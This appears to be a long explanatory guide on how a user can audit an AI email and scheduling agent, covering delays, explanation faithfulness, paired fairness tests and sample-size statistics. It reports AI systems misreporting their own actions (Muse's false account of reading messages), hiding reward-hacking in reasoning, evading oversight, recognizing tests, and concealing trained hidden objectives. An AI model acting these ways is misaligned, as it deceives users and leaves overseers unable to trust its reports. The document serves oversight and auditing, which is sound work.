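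Messages that the agent postponed need a different check, because the mistake to look for is the delay. Engadget reports that Anthropic says users will be able to set how often Duet contacts them and on which topics. A user who asks for fewer interruptions will probably have more messages waiting. If Dana's summary showed when each message arrived, she could see which had waited longest. A message that the agent keeps postponing never reaches the summary, so she should count anything it has held for more than a week as archived and include it in her sample.

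### Who waits, and whose meeting moves

Users can also easily miss what is left out of their calendar, as research on an older assistant shows. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft service in which people copied an assistant called Cal into their emails, and software and paid workers together arranged the meeting. In the last trial, 178 users delegated 1,894 meetings in under five months, and Cal arranged 1,626 of them.

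Cal wrote to people individually to spare them unnecessary email, so each person saw only a small part of the exchange. It offered times that suited the organizer, and invitees had to check their own calendars and reply. Fourteen percent of requests never got a response. One recruiter learned that Cal was too pushy when a job candidate complained, but other invitees may have felt the same and kept quiet. Users also tended not to use Cal with people senior to them, so the extra work probably fell more on their equals and juniors.

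*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of how agents share this kind of burden. Five agents with private calendars had to arrange five three-agent meetings. Moving an existing commitment carried a penalty, and the researchers compared the result with the best possible schedule. When some commitments had higher penalties than others, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both completed about 77 percent of their meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini's calendars took on 1.49 points of avoidable disruption per game, against 0.24 for Llama's. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own penalties or constraints in 6 percent of its messages, compared with 29 percent for the other models. It therefore revealed little private information, but the other agents had less information for deciding who should move a commitment.

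Even when nobody has to move, a booked meeting may not be a good one. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) presents a training method in which any time that both sides can make completes the task, and a separate score measures how well it suits the user:

score = (*v* − *v*_min) / (*v*_max − *v*_min)

Here *v* is the value the user places on the chosen time, and the other two terms are her lowest and highest values for any time. If Dana rates her best time 0.9, her worst 0.1, and Thursday at four 0.3, a meeting then scores 0.25. The score doesn't include how much the client values that time.

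*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a year of clashing meetings for ten invented users. For each clash, the agent accepted one of five overlapping meetings, declined the rest, and then received feedback. GPT-5 chose wrongly 35 percent of the time, and its error rate fell by only about 9 percent between the first quarter of the year and the last. Newer models probably do better, but Dana's agent won't get that feedback unless she reviews what it declined.

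A user could check what the agent filtered out or put off once a month, using three measures calculated for each correspondent. Suppose a small client asked for five meetings last month.

| Measure | Calculation | Small client's result |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | Middle value of the working days between each request and the meeting | 3 days |
| Share of moves borne | Times the agent moved one of his meetings, divided by all the moves it made | 4 of 10, or 40% |
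| Share of requests declined | Requests the agent turned down, divided by all his requests | 1 of 5, or 20% |

The client waited 2, 3, 3 and 15 days for his four meetings. The median of 3 days looks fine, but it doesn't reflect the 15-day wait. It also leaves out the request the agent declined, since that never led to a meeting. Dana should also look at the longest wait and check whether the client himself asked for a later date.

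His share of the moves looks very high, given that he had only four of the month's 48 meetings. Three of the four moves were of the same meeting, which is why he waited 15 days for it. The fourth shifted a call by half an hour. The measure counts all four equally and doesn't distinguish moves the agent chose from moves the client requested. With so few meetings, one bad week can produce a high figure, so Dana would need several months of data to tell whether the agent regularly moves small clients first.

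The share of requests declined depends on what the agent counts as a request. The same client also wrote that it would be nice to catch up sometime, and the agent archived that message. If Dana includes it, two of his six requests didn't lead to a meeting. An agent can also avoid declining a request by proposing unworkable times until the person gives up. Dana would catch both problems if she counted every request that hadn't led to a meeting within 30 days.

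None of the three measures would show Dana who gets the inconvenient hours. If the agent always offers a client in Singapore ten at night, his time, and he always accepts, the measures will show a short wait, no moves and no refusals. Dana could find this out by displaying her calendar in his time zone. But she would have to ask a client in her own city to learn that he has to collect his children at four.

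## Can the agent's own explanation be trusted?

When Dana finds that the agent archived a message she should have seen, the quickest way to investigate is to ask the agent why. Its answer will be clear, but it can be wrong even when the agent is working normally, because the model writes the answer after the decision and may have no information about what caused the decision.

### Logs, reasoning text and later answers

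Dana might have three kinds of evidence about a decision, illustrated below with the message from her client of nine years.

| | Who writes it, and when | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System log | The software, as the agent acts | 10:42. Opened email and one memory note. Archived email. |
| Reasoning text | The model, before it acts | He's a client, but he says there's no hurry. Nothing due this week. Archive. |
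| Later answer | The model, when Dana asks | I archived it because it was a general update that didn't need a reply. |

The log records what the agent did but not why. The agent's written reasoning can affect its decision, because each word a model generates depends on the text before it. Writing "nothing due this week", for example, can make the agent more likely to archive the email. But much of the calculation happens inside the model and never appears in words. Providers also often show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the text itself.

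An explanation given later has the weakest connection to why the agent acted. Suppose Dana asks on Thursday why the agent archived an email on Monday. The software sends the model her question, the email, and perhaps the line from the log. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, and a likely reply to her question is a sensible reason for archiving that email. The model's internal calculations from Monday are probably gone, and the provider may have replaced the model since. So the model is much like a stranger who reads the email and guesses why someone archived it. The guess may be right, but a wrong one would sound just as plausible.

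A model can give a false account of its own reasoning even when it has nothing to gain from doing so. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model estimated the sum along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

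People, too, can explain a choice without mentioning what influenced it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason.

Models seem to have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in a model's calculations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. But the model was reporting on calculations still in progress, while Dana is asking about a decision from three days ago.

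### What Muse told Jason Aten

Jason Aten, the columnist who was sure he had refused Muse access to his texts, received a false explanation of this kind. On September 19, 2026, Muse suggested that he write a column based on a text conversation he was having with his podcast co-host about the new iPhones. It also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. When Aten asked how it knew, Muse answered that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the information to the app on his phone. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that Muse also said it had no access to his chat history.

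Aten then found that message syncing was switched on and had reached row 187,462 of his Mac's Messages database. That number is a position in the database, so it doesn't show how many messages Muse copied, but reading a few notifications wouldn't explain why syncing was on and had reached that row.

Meta replied on September 30 that Muse can read Messages only if the user turns on both Muse's Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that opens almost every file on the computer. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, the Meta executive David Singleton also said that Muse had described what happened inaccurately. The sync record and Meta's knowledge of its own software established that the agent's explanation was wrong. Aten and Meta agreed on this, though they disagreed about whether he had given permission.

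It is still unclear whether Muse had permission to read the Messages database. According to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace* (2026), Aten says that Full Disk Access was off and that Muse wasn't in the Mac's list of apps with that access. In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), the software developer Manton Reece describes trying to reproduce the access. He added code to his own Mac app to read the database, and macOS blocked it. When he tried to reach the database by controlling another app, macOS asked for his consent, and Aten would have noticed such a request. These results make it unlikely that Muse read the database without Full Disk Access, but they don't show which settings were on when Muse wrote to Aten. Reece concludes that this is very hard to find out afterwards.

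Patrick Wardle, a macOS security expert, doubted part of Meta's defense. He says in TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l’Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse* that an app with Full Disk Access can read a user's chats and nearly everything else. If so, macOS enforces only one of Meta's two conditions, and users have to trust Meta to enforce the other.

Centrum.cz suggests that a forensic examination of the Mac, or reproducing the incident, could settle the matter. A dated record of who switched on each permission would have been much simpler. A record of the data Muse read before it suggested the column would have answered Aten's original question without relying on the model's account.

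### Leaked or invented bank balances

A message that seems to come from nowhere can be even harder to explain. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters story, describes more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about unwanted behavior by Muse. One employee regularly received weather and tide updates for fishing. One day Muse added that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, and he worried that he was seeing someone else's balances. Other employees received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and products they hadn't ordered.

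Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, made up by the model, and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had leaked the information or invented it. The exact figures don't show which happened, since a language model can invent a balance to the cent as easily as a round number. Asking Muse where a figure came from wouldn't settle it either, because Muse could invent the source too.

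The employee's own log could have ruled out the possibility that he had connected a bank and forgotten about it. To tell whether the balances were leaked or made up, someone at Meta would have had to check what data the model received before it wrote the message, and whether any user had those balances that day. An ordinary user can't look at other people's accounts and would have to trust the company's answer.

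Reuters had more success investigating the case of the Muse user whose agent reminded her to answer her sister on Signal. It worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit research group, and asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. On an Android phone, Muse retrieved them from push notifications, using a permission granted during setup. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Reuters could identify the likely route because anyone could repeat these tests, which isn't possible with a stray message about a bank balance.

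These tests also show why Muse's answer to Aten was plausible. Muse can read messages from notifications on Android, so its explanation would have been reasonable on another device.

### Does reasoning text name the real causes?

Reasoning text might seem more reliable because the model writes it before acting. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thought it was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged using it.

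Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both acknowledged it less often on harder questions. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The models often built a detailed argument for the answer the hint had given them.

The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw, such as a hint pointing to a wrong answer that the scoring counted as right. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

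For Dana, a memory note could act like one of these hints. Suppose a note that certain clients are patient tips the agent toward archiving 40 of their emails. If the reasoning text mentioned the note only a quarter of the time, she would see it in 10 cases. In the other 30, she might read a careful discussion of the email's contents and never suspect that the note played a part. A log of the notes that the software gave the model would list it in all 40 cases, though she couldn't tell from the log whether the note made a difference.

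The evidence is more encouraging for difficult tasks. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports a similar experiment by the evaluation group METR, with more complicated hints. When a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, it nearly always wrote those steps down. This suggests that Dana could learn more from the text her agent writes while rearranging six people's meetings than from the text it writes while archiving an email, because deciding to archive takes so little work.

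These models are all much less capable than those of late 2026, and newer ones may acknowledge more of what influences them. But more capable models can still fail to disclose what they do. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Internal tests had found that the model didn't consistently disclose its actions and could sometimes evade human oversight, Eastern Eye reports, citing Reuters. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model hadn't met the company's safety bar.

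It is worse for a user when an agent fails to disclose an action than when it gives a poor reason for one, because she may not know to ask about it. With a good log, an omission is also easier to detect than a poor reason. Duet writes its own updates about its work, so if an update listed replies to three clients and the sent folder contained four replies, Dana would know the update had left one out.

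### Testing an explanation

Dana can test the agent's explanation by using it to predict what the agent will do with other emails. Suppose the agent archived the client's newsletter announcing that its head of operations was leaving, and said it did so because the email was a newsletter. If that was the reason, the same news in an ordinary email should reach her.

She could first check the mail she already has. If the agent has shown her several other newsletters this month, its explanation is at best incomplete. This check takes a couple of minutes, but those newsletters probably differed from this one in many ways, so she can't tell which difference mattered.

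For a better test, she would copy the email and remove only the logo, the issue number and the unsubscribe link. The agent would then judge both versions with the same instructions, memory and model, without moving anything or saving what it learned. A model can decide differently when it sees the same text twice, so she should run each version several times.

She should also test deadlines as a possible cause, because her earlier reconstruction suggested that the agent looks for them. She could ask for a reply by Thursday in both versions. The results below are invented.

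| Times the agent showed the message, out of 10 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter format | 0 | 9 |
| Ordinary email | 1 | 10 |

Removing the newsletter format changed the outcome in only one run out of 10, while adding a deadline changed it in nine. The agent's explanation was wrong, or at least left out the main cause. If Dana had believed it, she might have told the agent to show her any newsletter from a client, which wouldn't have helped the next client who wrote an ordinary email without a deadline.

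Testing only the newsletter format could have misled Dana in another way. Suppose the agent archives any email that looks like a newsletter and any email without a deadline. This email has both features, so the agent would still archive it if she changed only one, even though its explanation named a real cause. Dana would see this only by changing both. Of the four possible versions, the agent would show her the ordinary email with a deadline and archive the rest.

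This kind of test is practical only if the provider lets users run their own agent on altered messages. Pasting the email into a new chat wouldn't be equivalent, because the chatbot might lack the agent's memory or use a different model. Even a proper test covers just one email, so Dana would need paired tests on many messages to find out whether the agent treats a group of people differently.

### Tying claims to the record

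Dana couldn't test every explanation this way, but another AI system could compare the agent's behavior with the record and show her the parts worth checking. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in software development. They gave AI monitors the record of an agent's work and asked them to find decisions the user should verify, along with the evidence for each.

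In one test, the researchers made five changes to each program. Each change altered what the program did, but the program still passed its existing checks. For example, a program meant to count only exact matches might now accept answers with a similar meaning. The monitor had to notice that the program no longer matched its written description. In another test, the researchers took 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor had to identify the decision that the user was about to object to.

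Sun and colleagues also built a tool that organizes the record before the monitor reads it. For a coding session, the tool groups together what the user asked for, what the agent did, and what it told the user. Each piece keeps a link to its original place in the record. The tool sorts by fixed rules and doesn't use a language model, so no model can rewrite the evidence at this stage, though the monitor still has to interpret it.

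In the 100 real sessions, the eight models tested as monitors averaged about 0.42 out of 1 for identifying the right decision when they read the original record, and about 0.47 when they read the organized version. Seven of the eight improved. Scores for finding the supporting evidence rose by about 0.06. These gains are useful, but even the best model scored only 0.52 for identifying decisions, so a user couldn't assume that a monitor had found everything she needed to check. The scores also measure only the monitors' performance, so they are indirect evidence that people would oversee an agent better with a monitor's help.

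The method should carry over best to the agent's claims about its work. If Dana's morning summary included the line "No client is waiting for an answer", the software could attach a list of the client emails the agent had opened and what it did with each. She could then notice if a client was missing. Checking the evidence might even be easier than in programming, because she can read an email in half a minute, while an expert can take much longer to judge a change to a program.

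The decisions that matter would be harder to identify. The software tests had detailed descriptions of what each program should do, but Dana has given her agent only a few sentences. In the real sessions, the programmers' objections gave the researchers a correct answer to compare with the monitor's. Dana rarely gets the chance to object to a wrongly archived email. The monitor would also need a record of every message that arrived, since an action log can omit the ones the agent ignored.

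### Why explanations are still useful

It is still useful for Dana to ask why. Suppose she asks why the agent didn't show her a message from her client of nine years, and it answers, "You told me to show you client messages that need an answer this week, and he said there was no hurry." She can't be sure that this caused Monday's decision, but she has learned in a few seconds that the agent can read her instruction this way. She can then reword the instruction to prevent that reading.

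An explanation that reveals a problem is therefore more useful than one that reassures her. If the agent gives a reason she dislikes, she has grounds to clarify her instruction even if the reason is invented. But if it says that it treats all her clients equally, she learns very little, because a model could easily write that whether or not it was true.

She can also question the agent before it acts. On Monday morning she might give it five old emails and ask what it would do with each under her new instruction. If it says it would still archive a hesitant client's message, she can reword the instruction before it archives a new one. If it gets all five right, she should still check what it does with the next few emails that arrive, because describing how to handle an email and handling it are separate tasks for the model, much as adding 36 and 59 was separate from explaining how.

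## How can a user detect a systematic preference?

A *systematic preference* is a consistent tendency to treat some people or kinds of message better than others. To find out whether the agent has one, Dana has to compare its decisions, because its own assurance that it is fair would be weak evidence.

### Where a preference comes from

The source of a preference determines what Dana can do about it.

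| Source | Example | What Dana can change |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | She told the agent to answer clients before suppliers | The instruction |
| Her habits | She leaves one supplier's emails until Friday, so the agent now puts them off too | The agent's memory, if the product lets her edit it |
| The model | From the first day, the agent has drafted warmer replies to people with certain names | Very little, beyond adding an instruction against it and telling the provider |

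A preference that came with the model can look like one the agent learned from Dana. Suppose the model tends to treat men's requests as more pressing. The agent may then write a memory note that a male client "needs fast answers", and the note will seem to be the cause of the preference. Dana could run the same messages again with the memory switched off, and then without her instructions. If the preference remains after both changes, it probably came from the model, or from instructions by the provider that she can't see or remove.

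Such hidden instructions can override what the user asked for. In one of the billing-complaint tests by Zaman and colleagues, the user had asked to see anything from external customers, but under a hidden instruction, complaints counted against the agent's performance score. The agent archived all four complaints that the user should have seen. Reviewing the user's own instructions and habits would not have explained why.

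### Why a gap isn't yet evidence of bias

In Dana's log, 80 of 100 messages from large clients got a reply the same day, compared with 60 of 100 from small clients. The difference no longer looks like favoritism once she separates the urgent messages from the rest.

| Answered the same day | Large clients | Small clients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages | 72 of 80 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Other messages | 8 of 20 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
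| All messages | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The agent answered urgent messages from large and small clients at the same rate, and its reply rate for other messages was also the same for both groups. Large clients got more same-day replies because more of their messages were urgent. Equal totals can also hide a preference. If small clients sent more urgent messages and both groups still got same-day replies 70 percent of the time, the agent would be favoring large clients.

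The result depends on who decides what is urgent. If the agent labels the messages and is quicker to call a large client's message urgent, sorting by its labels would hide a real preference. Dana should judge urgency herself, with the senders' names hidden. At half a minute each, the 200 messages would take her 100 minutes. Even then, she might underrate people who play down their own needs, as her client of nine years did.

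### How many messages a comparison needs

Small samples produce gaps by luck. Select Statistics, a statistics firm, gives a formula for the number of messages *n* that Dana would need from each group:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true rates of same-day replies. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives Dana a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if the rates are equal (a 5 percent significance level). Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80 percent power).

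For rates of 80 and 60 percent, *n* is 2.8² × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.2², or about 78. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 83, so 80 is a reasonable target.

| True rates | Messages needed from each group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | About 80 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |

The last row matters for rare outcomes, such as declined meeting requests. Dana could easily miss an agent declining one group's requests twice as often as the other's, because a good chance of detecting the difference requires 430 requests from each group.

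Checking how the agent treats one person is slower still. A client who writes four times a month would take 20 months to send 80 messages, and the provider would probably have changed the model by then. If Dana compared him with all her other clients together, she would need only about 47 messages from him, because she would know their rate quite precisely. Collecting those messages would still take about a year.

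Groups fill up faster when each client sends several messages. Twenty small clients who each write four times a month send 80 messages. But the formula assumes that messages are independent, and four messages from one client aren't. If the agent has a note that the client is patient, it may put off all four. A common correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of messages per person and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike the decisions about one person tend to be. With four messages each and a ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so Dana would need 128 messages from 32 clients in each group, and she may not have that many.

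Researchers who test language models often don't account for repeated answers to the same question. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, notes that accounting for them can more than triple the margin of error.

### False alarms among 150 people

If Dana tested each of her 150 regular correspondents against the rest at the 5 percent level, she should expect 150 × 0.05 = 7.5 false alarms, even with an agent that treated everyone alike. She could probably think of a plausible reason why the agent would mistreat each person flagged.

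The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Dana would count a result only if its *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, was below 0.05/150, or about 1 in 3,000. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. It also raises *z*₁ from 1.96 to about 3.59, so in the same-day example she would need 196 messages from each side instead of 80. A client who writes four times a month would take four years to send them.

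Working in two rounds makes more sense. Dana could use the old log to pick the ten people whose messages seem to fare worst, then test only those ten on new messages, at a significance level of 0.05/10, or 0.5 percent. She can't reuse the old messages for the test, because some people will be on the list through bad luck. Waiting for new messages takes months, though, and an experiment may give her an answer sooner.

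### The paired test

In a *paired test*, the agent gets two messages that differ in one feature, such as the sender's name. The idea comes from studies of hiring. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés that had either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications couldn't explain the gap.

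A user can test a mail agent for a systematic preference by giving it the same email twice with only the sender's name changed. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, but software can process an email and keep no trace of it, so the rest of the email can be an exact copy. OpenAI ran a similar test on a large scale, changing the user's name instead of a sender's. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of stored ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name.

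Suppose Dana suspects that her agent favors men. She takes 100 old client emails and makes two copies of each, one from Peter Hughes and one from Susan Hughes. She invents both names because the agent might favor someone whose earlier mail it has processed. She changes the name in the address, the signature and any quoted text, then runs the agent on the copies without letting it send or move mail or save anything to memory.

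| | Susan's copy shown | Susan's copy archived |
|---|---|---|
| Peter's copy shown | 50 | 11 |
| Peter's copy archived | 1 | 38 |

The name made no difference in 88 pairs. An exact McNemar test uses only the other 12, of which 11 favored Peter. If the name had no influence, each of those 12 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Twelve tosses have 4,096 possible outcomes, and 26 of them are at least as lopsided as 11 to 1 in either direction. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore 26/4,096, or about 0.006.

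Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The agent showed 61 of Peter's 100 emails and 51 of Susan's 100. If the two batches had contained different emails, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. Dana would then have needed about 380 emails in each batch for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first measuring how much a model's answers vary between identical runs. It cites a study in which two older models contradicted their own earlier answers 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time. Dana could run Peter's copies twice. If seven of the 100 decisions changed, ordinary variation could account for some of her 12 differing pairs. But it should favor Peter and Susan about equally often, so it wouldn't explain a split of 11 to 1.

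The *p*-value is convincing only if Dana planned this one comparison. If she had also tried nine other features, such as job titles and the size of the sender's firm, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.005, and her result would just miss it. She could check the result by repeating the test on 100 emails she hadn't used.

### When only one person can get the slot

Some preferences stay hidden as long as the agent can approve every request. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives emails asking for an article, a dataset or a CV. In a pilot, each model received one request at a time and approved every one, whatever the sender's country. When the models had to choose one of two people instead, they showed clear preferences between countries.

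Dana's agent faces the same kind of choice when two people want her only free hour on Thursday. She could give it two similar requests for that hour, then swap the names and run it again. She should also swap the order of the requests. In AlDahoul and colleagues' study, one small model, Llama, chose the first person 95 percent of the time when the requester from the richer region was listed first, and 55 percent of the time when the order was reversed. A test using only one order would have given a badly wrong estimate of how much the countries affected its choice.

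### What a changed name changes

A name like "Susan" suggests a woman, but it may also suggest an age, a nationality and a social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers were reacting to class instead of race, and found little evidence that they were. Dana could try a dozen pairs of names to make sure she isn't just measuring the agent's response to "Susan".

AlDahoul and colleagues found that country names are just as ambiguous. The three large models in their study strongly favored people from poor countries, which explained most of their apparent preference for people from the Global South, a loose term for poorer regions. When both countries were equally rich, the models showed little or no preference for the Global South. Georgia's name caused a different problem because it can also mean the American state, as Claude remarked in 39 percent of its explanations involving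 Georgia.

Researchers can separate such signals by varying them independently. *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents working together in companies, gave reviewing agents the same incorrect report and changed only the sender: a vice president of engineering, a senior lawyer, an intern, or an agent with no title. The vice president also controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance rating, so a reviewer that deferred might have been responding to either the title or the power. A follow-up experiment varied the two separately. Dana's large clients may also be long-standing ones who pay promptly, so she would need messages with different combinations of these features to know which one matters.

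Eloundou and colleagues point out that people in different groups write differently and about different things, and that their method, which changes only the name, can't detect bias that results from this. If the women among Dana's clients tend to write more tentatively, an agent that archives tentative emails will archive a larger share of their emails. Peter's and Susan's copies would still be treated the same, because their wording is identical. To detect this bias, Dana would have to keep the name and change the wording, as in her test of deadlines.

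### What a replay leaves out

When an agent receives a replayed email, it lacks the memory it would have from a real relationship. Peter and Susan have no history with Dana, so the test might show how the agent treats strangers more than how it treats clients. Memory can make a considerable difference. With one model, Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT the user's name either through a profile the user had written or through the chatbot's memory. Across 66 tasks, responses reflected harmful gender stereotypes roughly twice as often when the name came from memory. Eloundou and colleagues note that outside researchers can't fully reproduce the memory feature through the *API*, the connection that lets other software use the model.

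Dana could test the live agent by asking friends to write to it as invented clients, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote to employers. This would test the agent with its memory and current instructions. But she would get only a few pairs, and the agent might offer real meeting times to people who don't exist.

Conversations are also difficult to replay beyond the first message. If the agent answers Susan more coolly than it answers Peter, the real client's next email no longer fits, because the client wrote it in response to a warmer reply. A replay can therefore measure only the first decision, not how one cool reply leads to another.

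Testing outside the product can also change the results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's behavior in the same kinds of conversation through its ordinary chat interface and through the API. One older model, GPT-4o, showed almost twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in the chat interface.

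The amount of reasoning can also affect what a test reveals. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice and found that most of the damage didn't show in its answers when it reasoned first, but was plain when reasoning was switched off. The experiment wasn't about favoritism and used a much smaller model than current agents do. But if a provider saves money by having the agent sort mail with little reasoning, Dana should test it at that setting.

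### When the model changes

A test result applies to the version of the agent that produced it. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions about government policy twice a day for 30 days in autumn 2026. He identified three changes in the services behind them, none of which was obvious to users.

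On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 gave more neutral judgments. At its highest effort setting, it rated 14 percent of policies as having no material long-run effect on those days, compared with 2.5 percent on the other days before the release. Opus 5 returned to normal when Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic had documented no change to Opus 5's system prompt then, and Vasilyev doesn't know the cause. In Mistral's chatbot, the main visible sign of a lasting change was a renamed option, but the chatbot's confidence in its judgments also fell by about a point on a five-point scale.

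Dana should therefore run both copies of each email one right after the other. If she ran all of Peter's emails one week and all of Susan's the next, a change in the model could look like a preference for one of them. She could also keep her 100 pairs and run them again whenever the provider announces an update, and perhaps every month in between. She could still use the results from before an update to decide what to look for.

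### Can the agent tell that it is a test?

An agent might behave better in a test than with real mail if it can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations and work sessions came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Of the models tested from each company, the newest scored highest.

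A model can recognize a test without behaving differently. In one study Kaplan cites, models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. In another, researchers trained a model to act differently whenever it recognized a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one frontier model mentioned being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether it was misaligned.

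A fairness test may be especially unreliable if the agent can easily recognize it as one. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Claude to choose between two people who differed only in nationality, it refused in about 3 percent of cases, typically objecting that the choice would be discriminatory. Dana's test is harder to recognize because the emails are real apart from the name, and the agent never sees Peter's copy and Susan's copy together. She should still check that the agent's instructions don't reveal that it is in a test mode.

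### How much access an audit needs

Paired tests work best when the person running them already suspects a particular preference. Dana thought of gender, so she tested names. If the agent favors people who mention its provider's products, Dana may never think to test for that.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. That is encouraging, but the teams had specialist auditing tools and knew the model might be hiding something.

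Exercises like that are hard to repeat, since a team that knows the answer can't search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior and had an AI investigator examine them. Models with one of these behaviors gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much as a mail agent might favor one group of correspondents. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation alone. It did far better with a tool that made the model write the *user's* side of a conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator where to look. The investigator then identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

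Across all 56 models, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58 percent with the best tool, which made the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. Neither technique requires looking inside the model, but an ordinary user of a mail agent can't use either.

Researchers disagree about how far such outside testing can go. With *black-box* access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box testing can prove that a problem exists but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the cause. The paper calls for auditors to have *white-box* access, to examine the model's internal calculations and retrain it, and *outside-the-box*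 access to information such as the training data and the company's own test results. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices or run their analyses remotely without copying the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and puts more weight on its strengths. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, works for any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues' results give this view some support, since tools that examined the inside of the model did worse overall than the best black-box tools. But they trained their models to have narrow, artificial quirks, and real preferences may be more diffuse.

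Dana could answer her question about Peter and Susan with black-box access to her own agent, provided it included the agent's memory and current settings. Looking inside the model wouldn't tell her much more, because any capable language model encodes the fact that Susan is usually a woman's name, and she needs to find out whether that affects her mail. To learn *why* the agent favors Peter, or to find preferences she hasn't thought of, someone would need the wider access that Casper and colleagues describe.

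### What a provider could test for everyone

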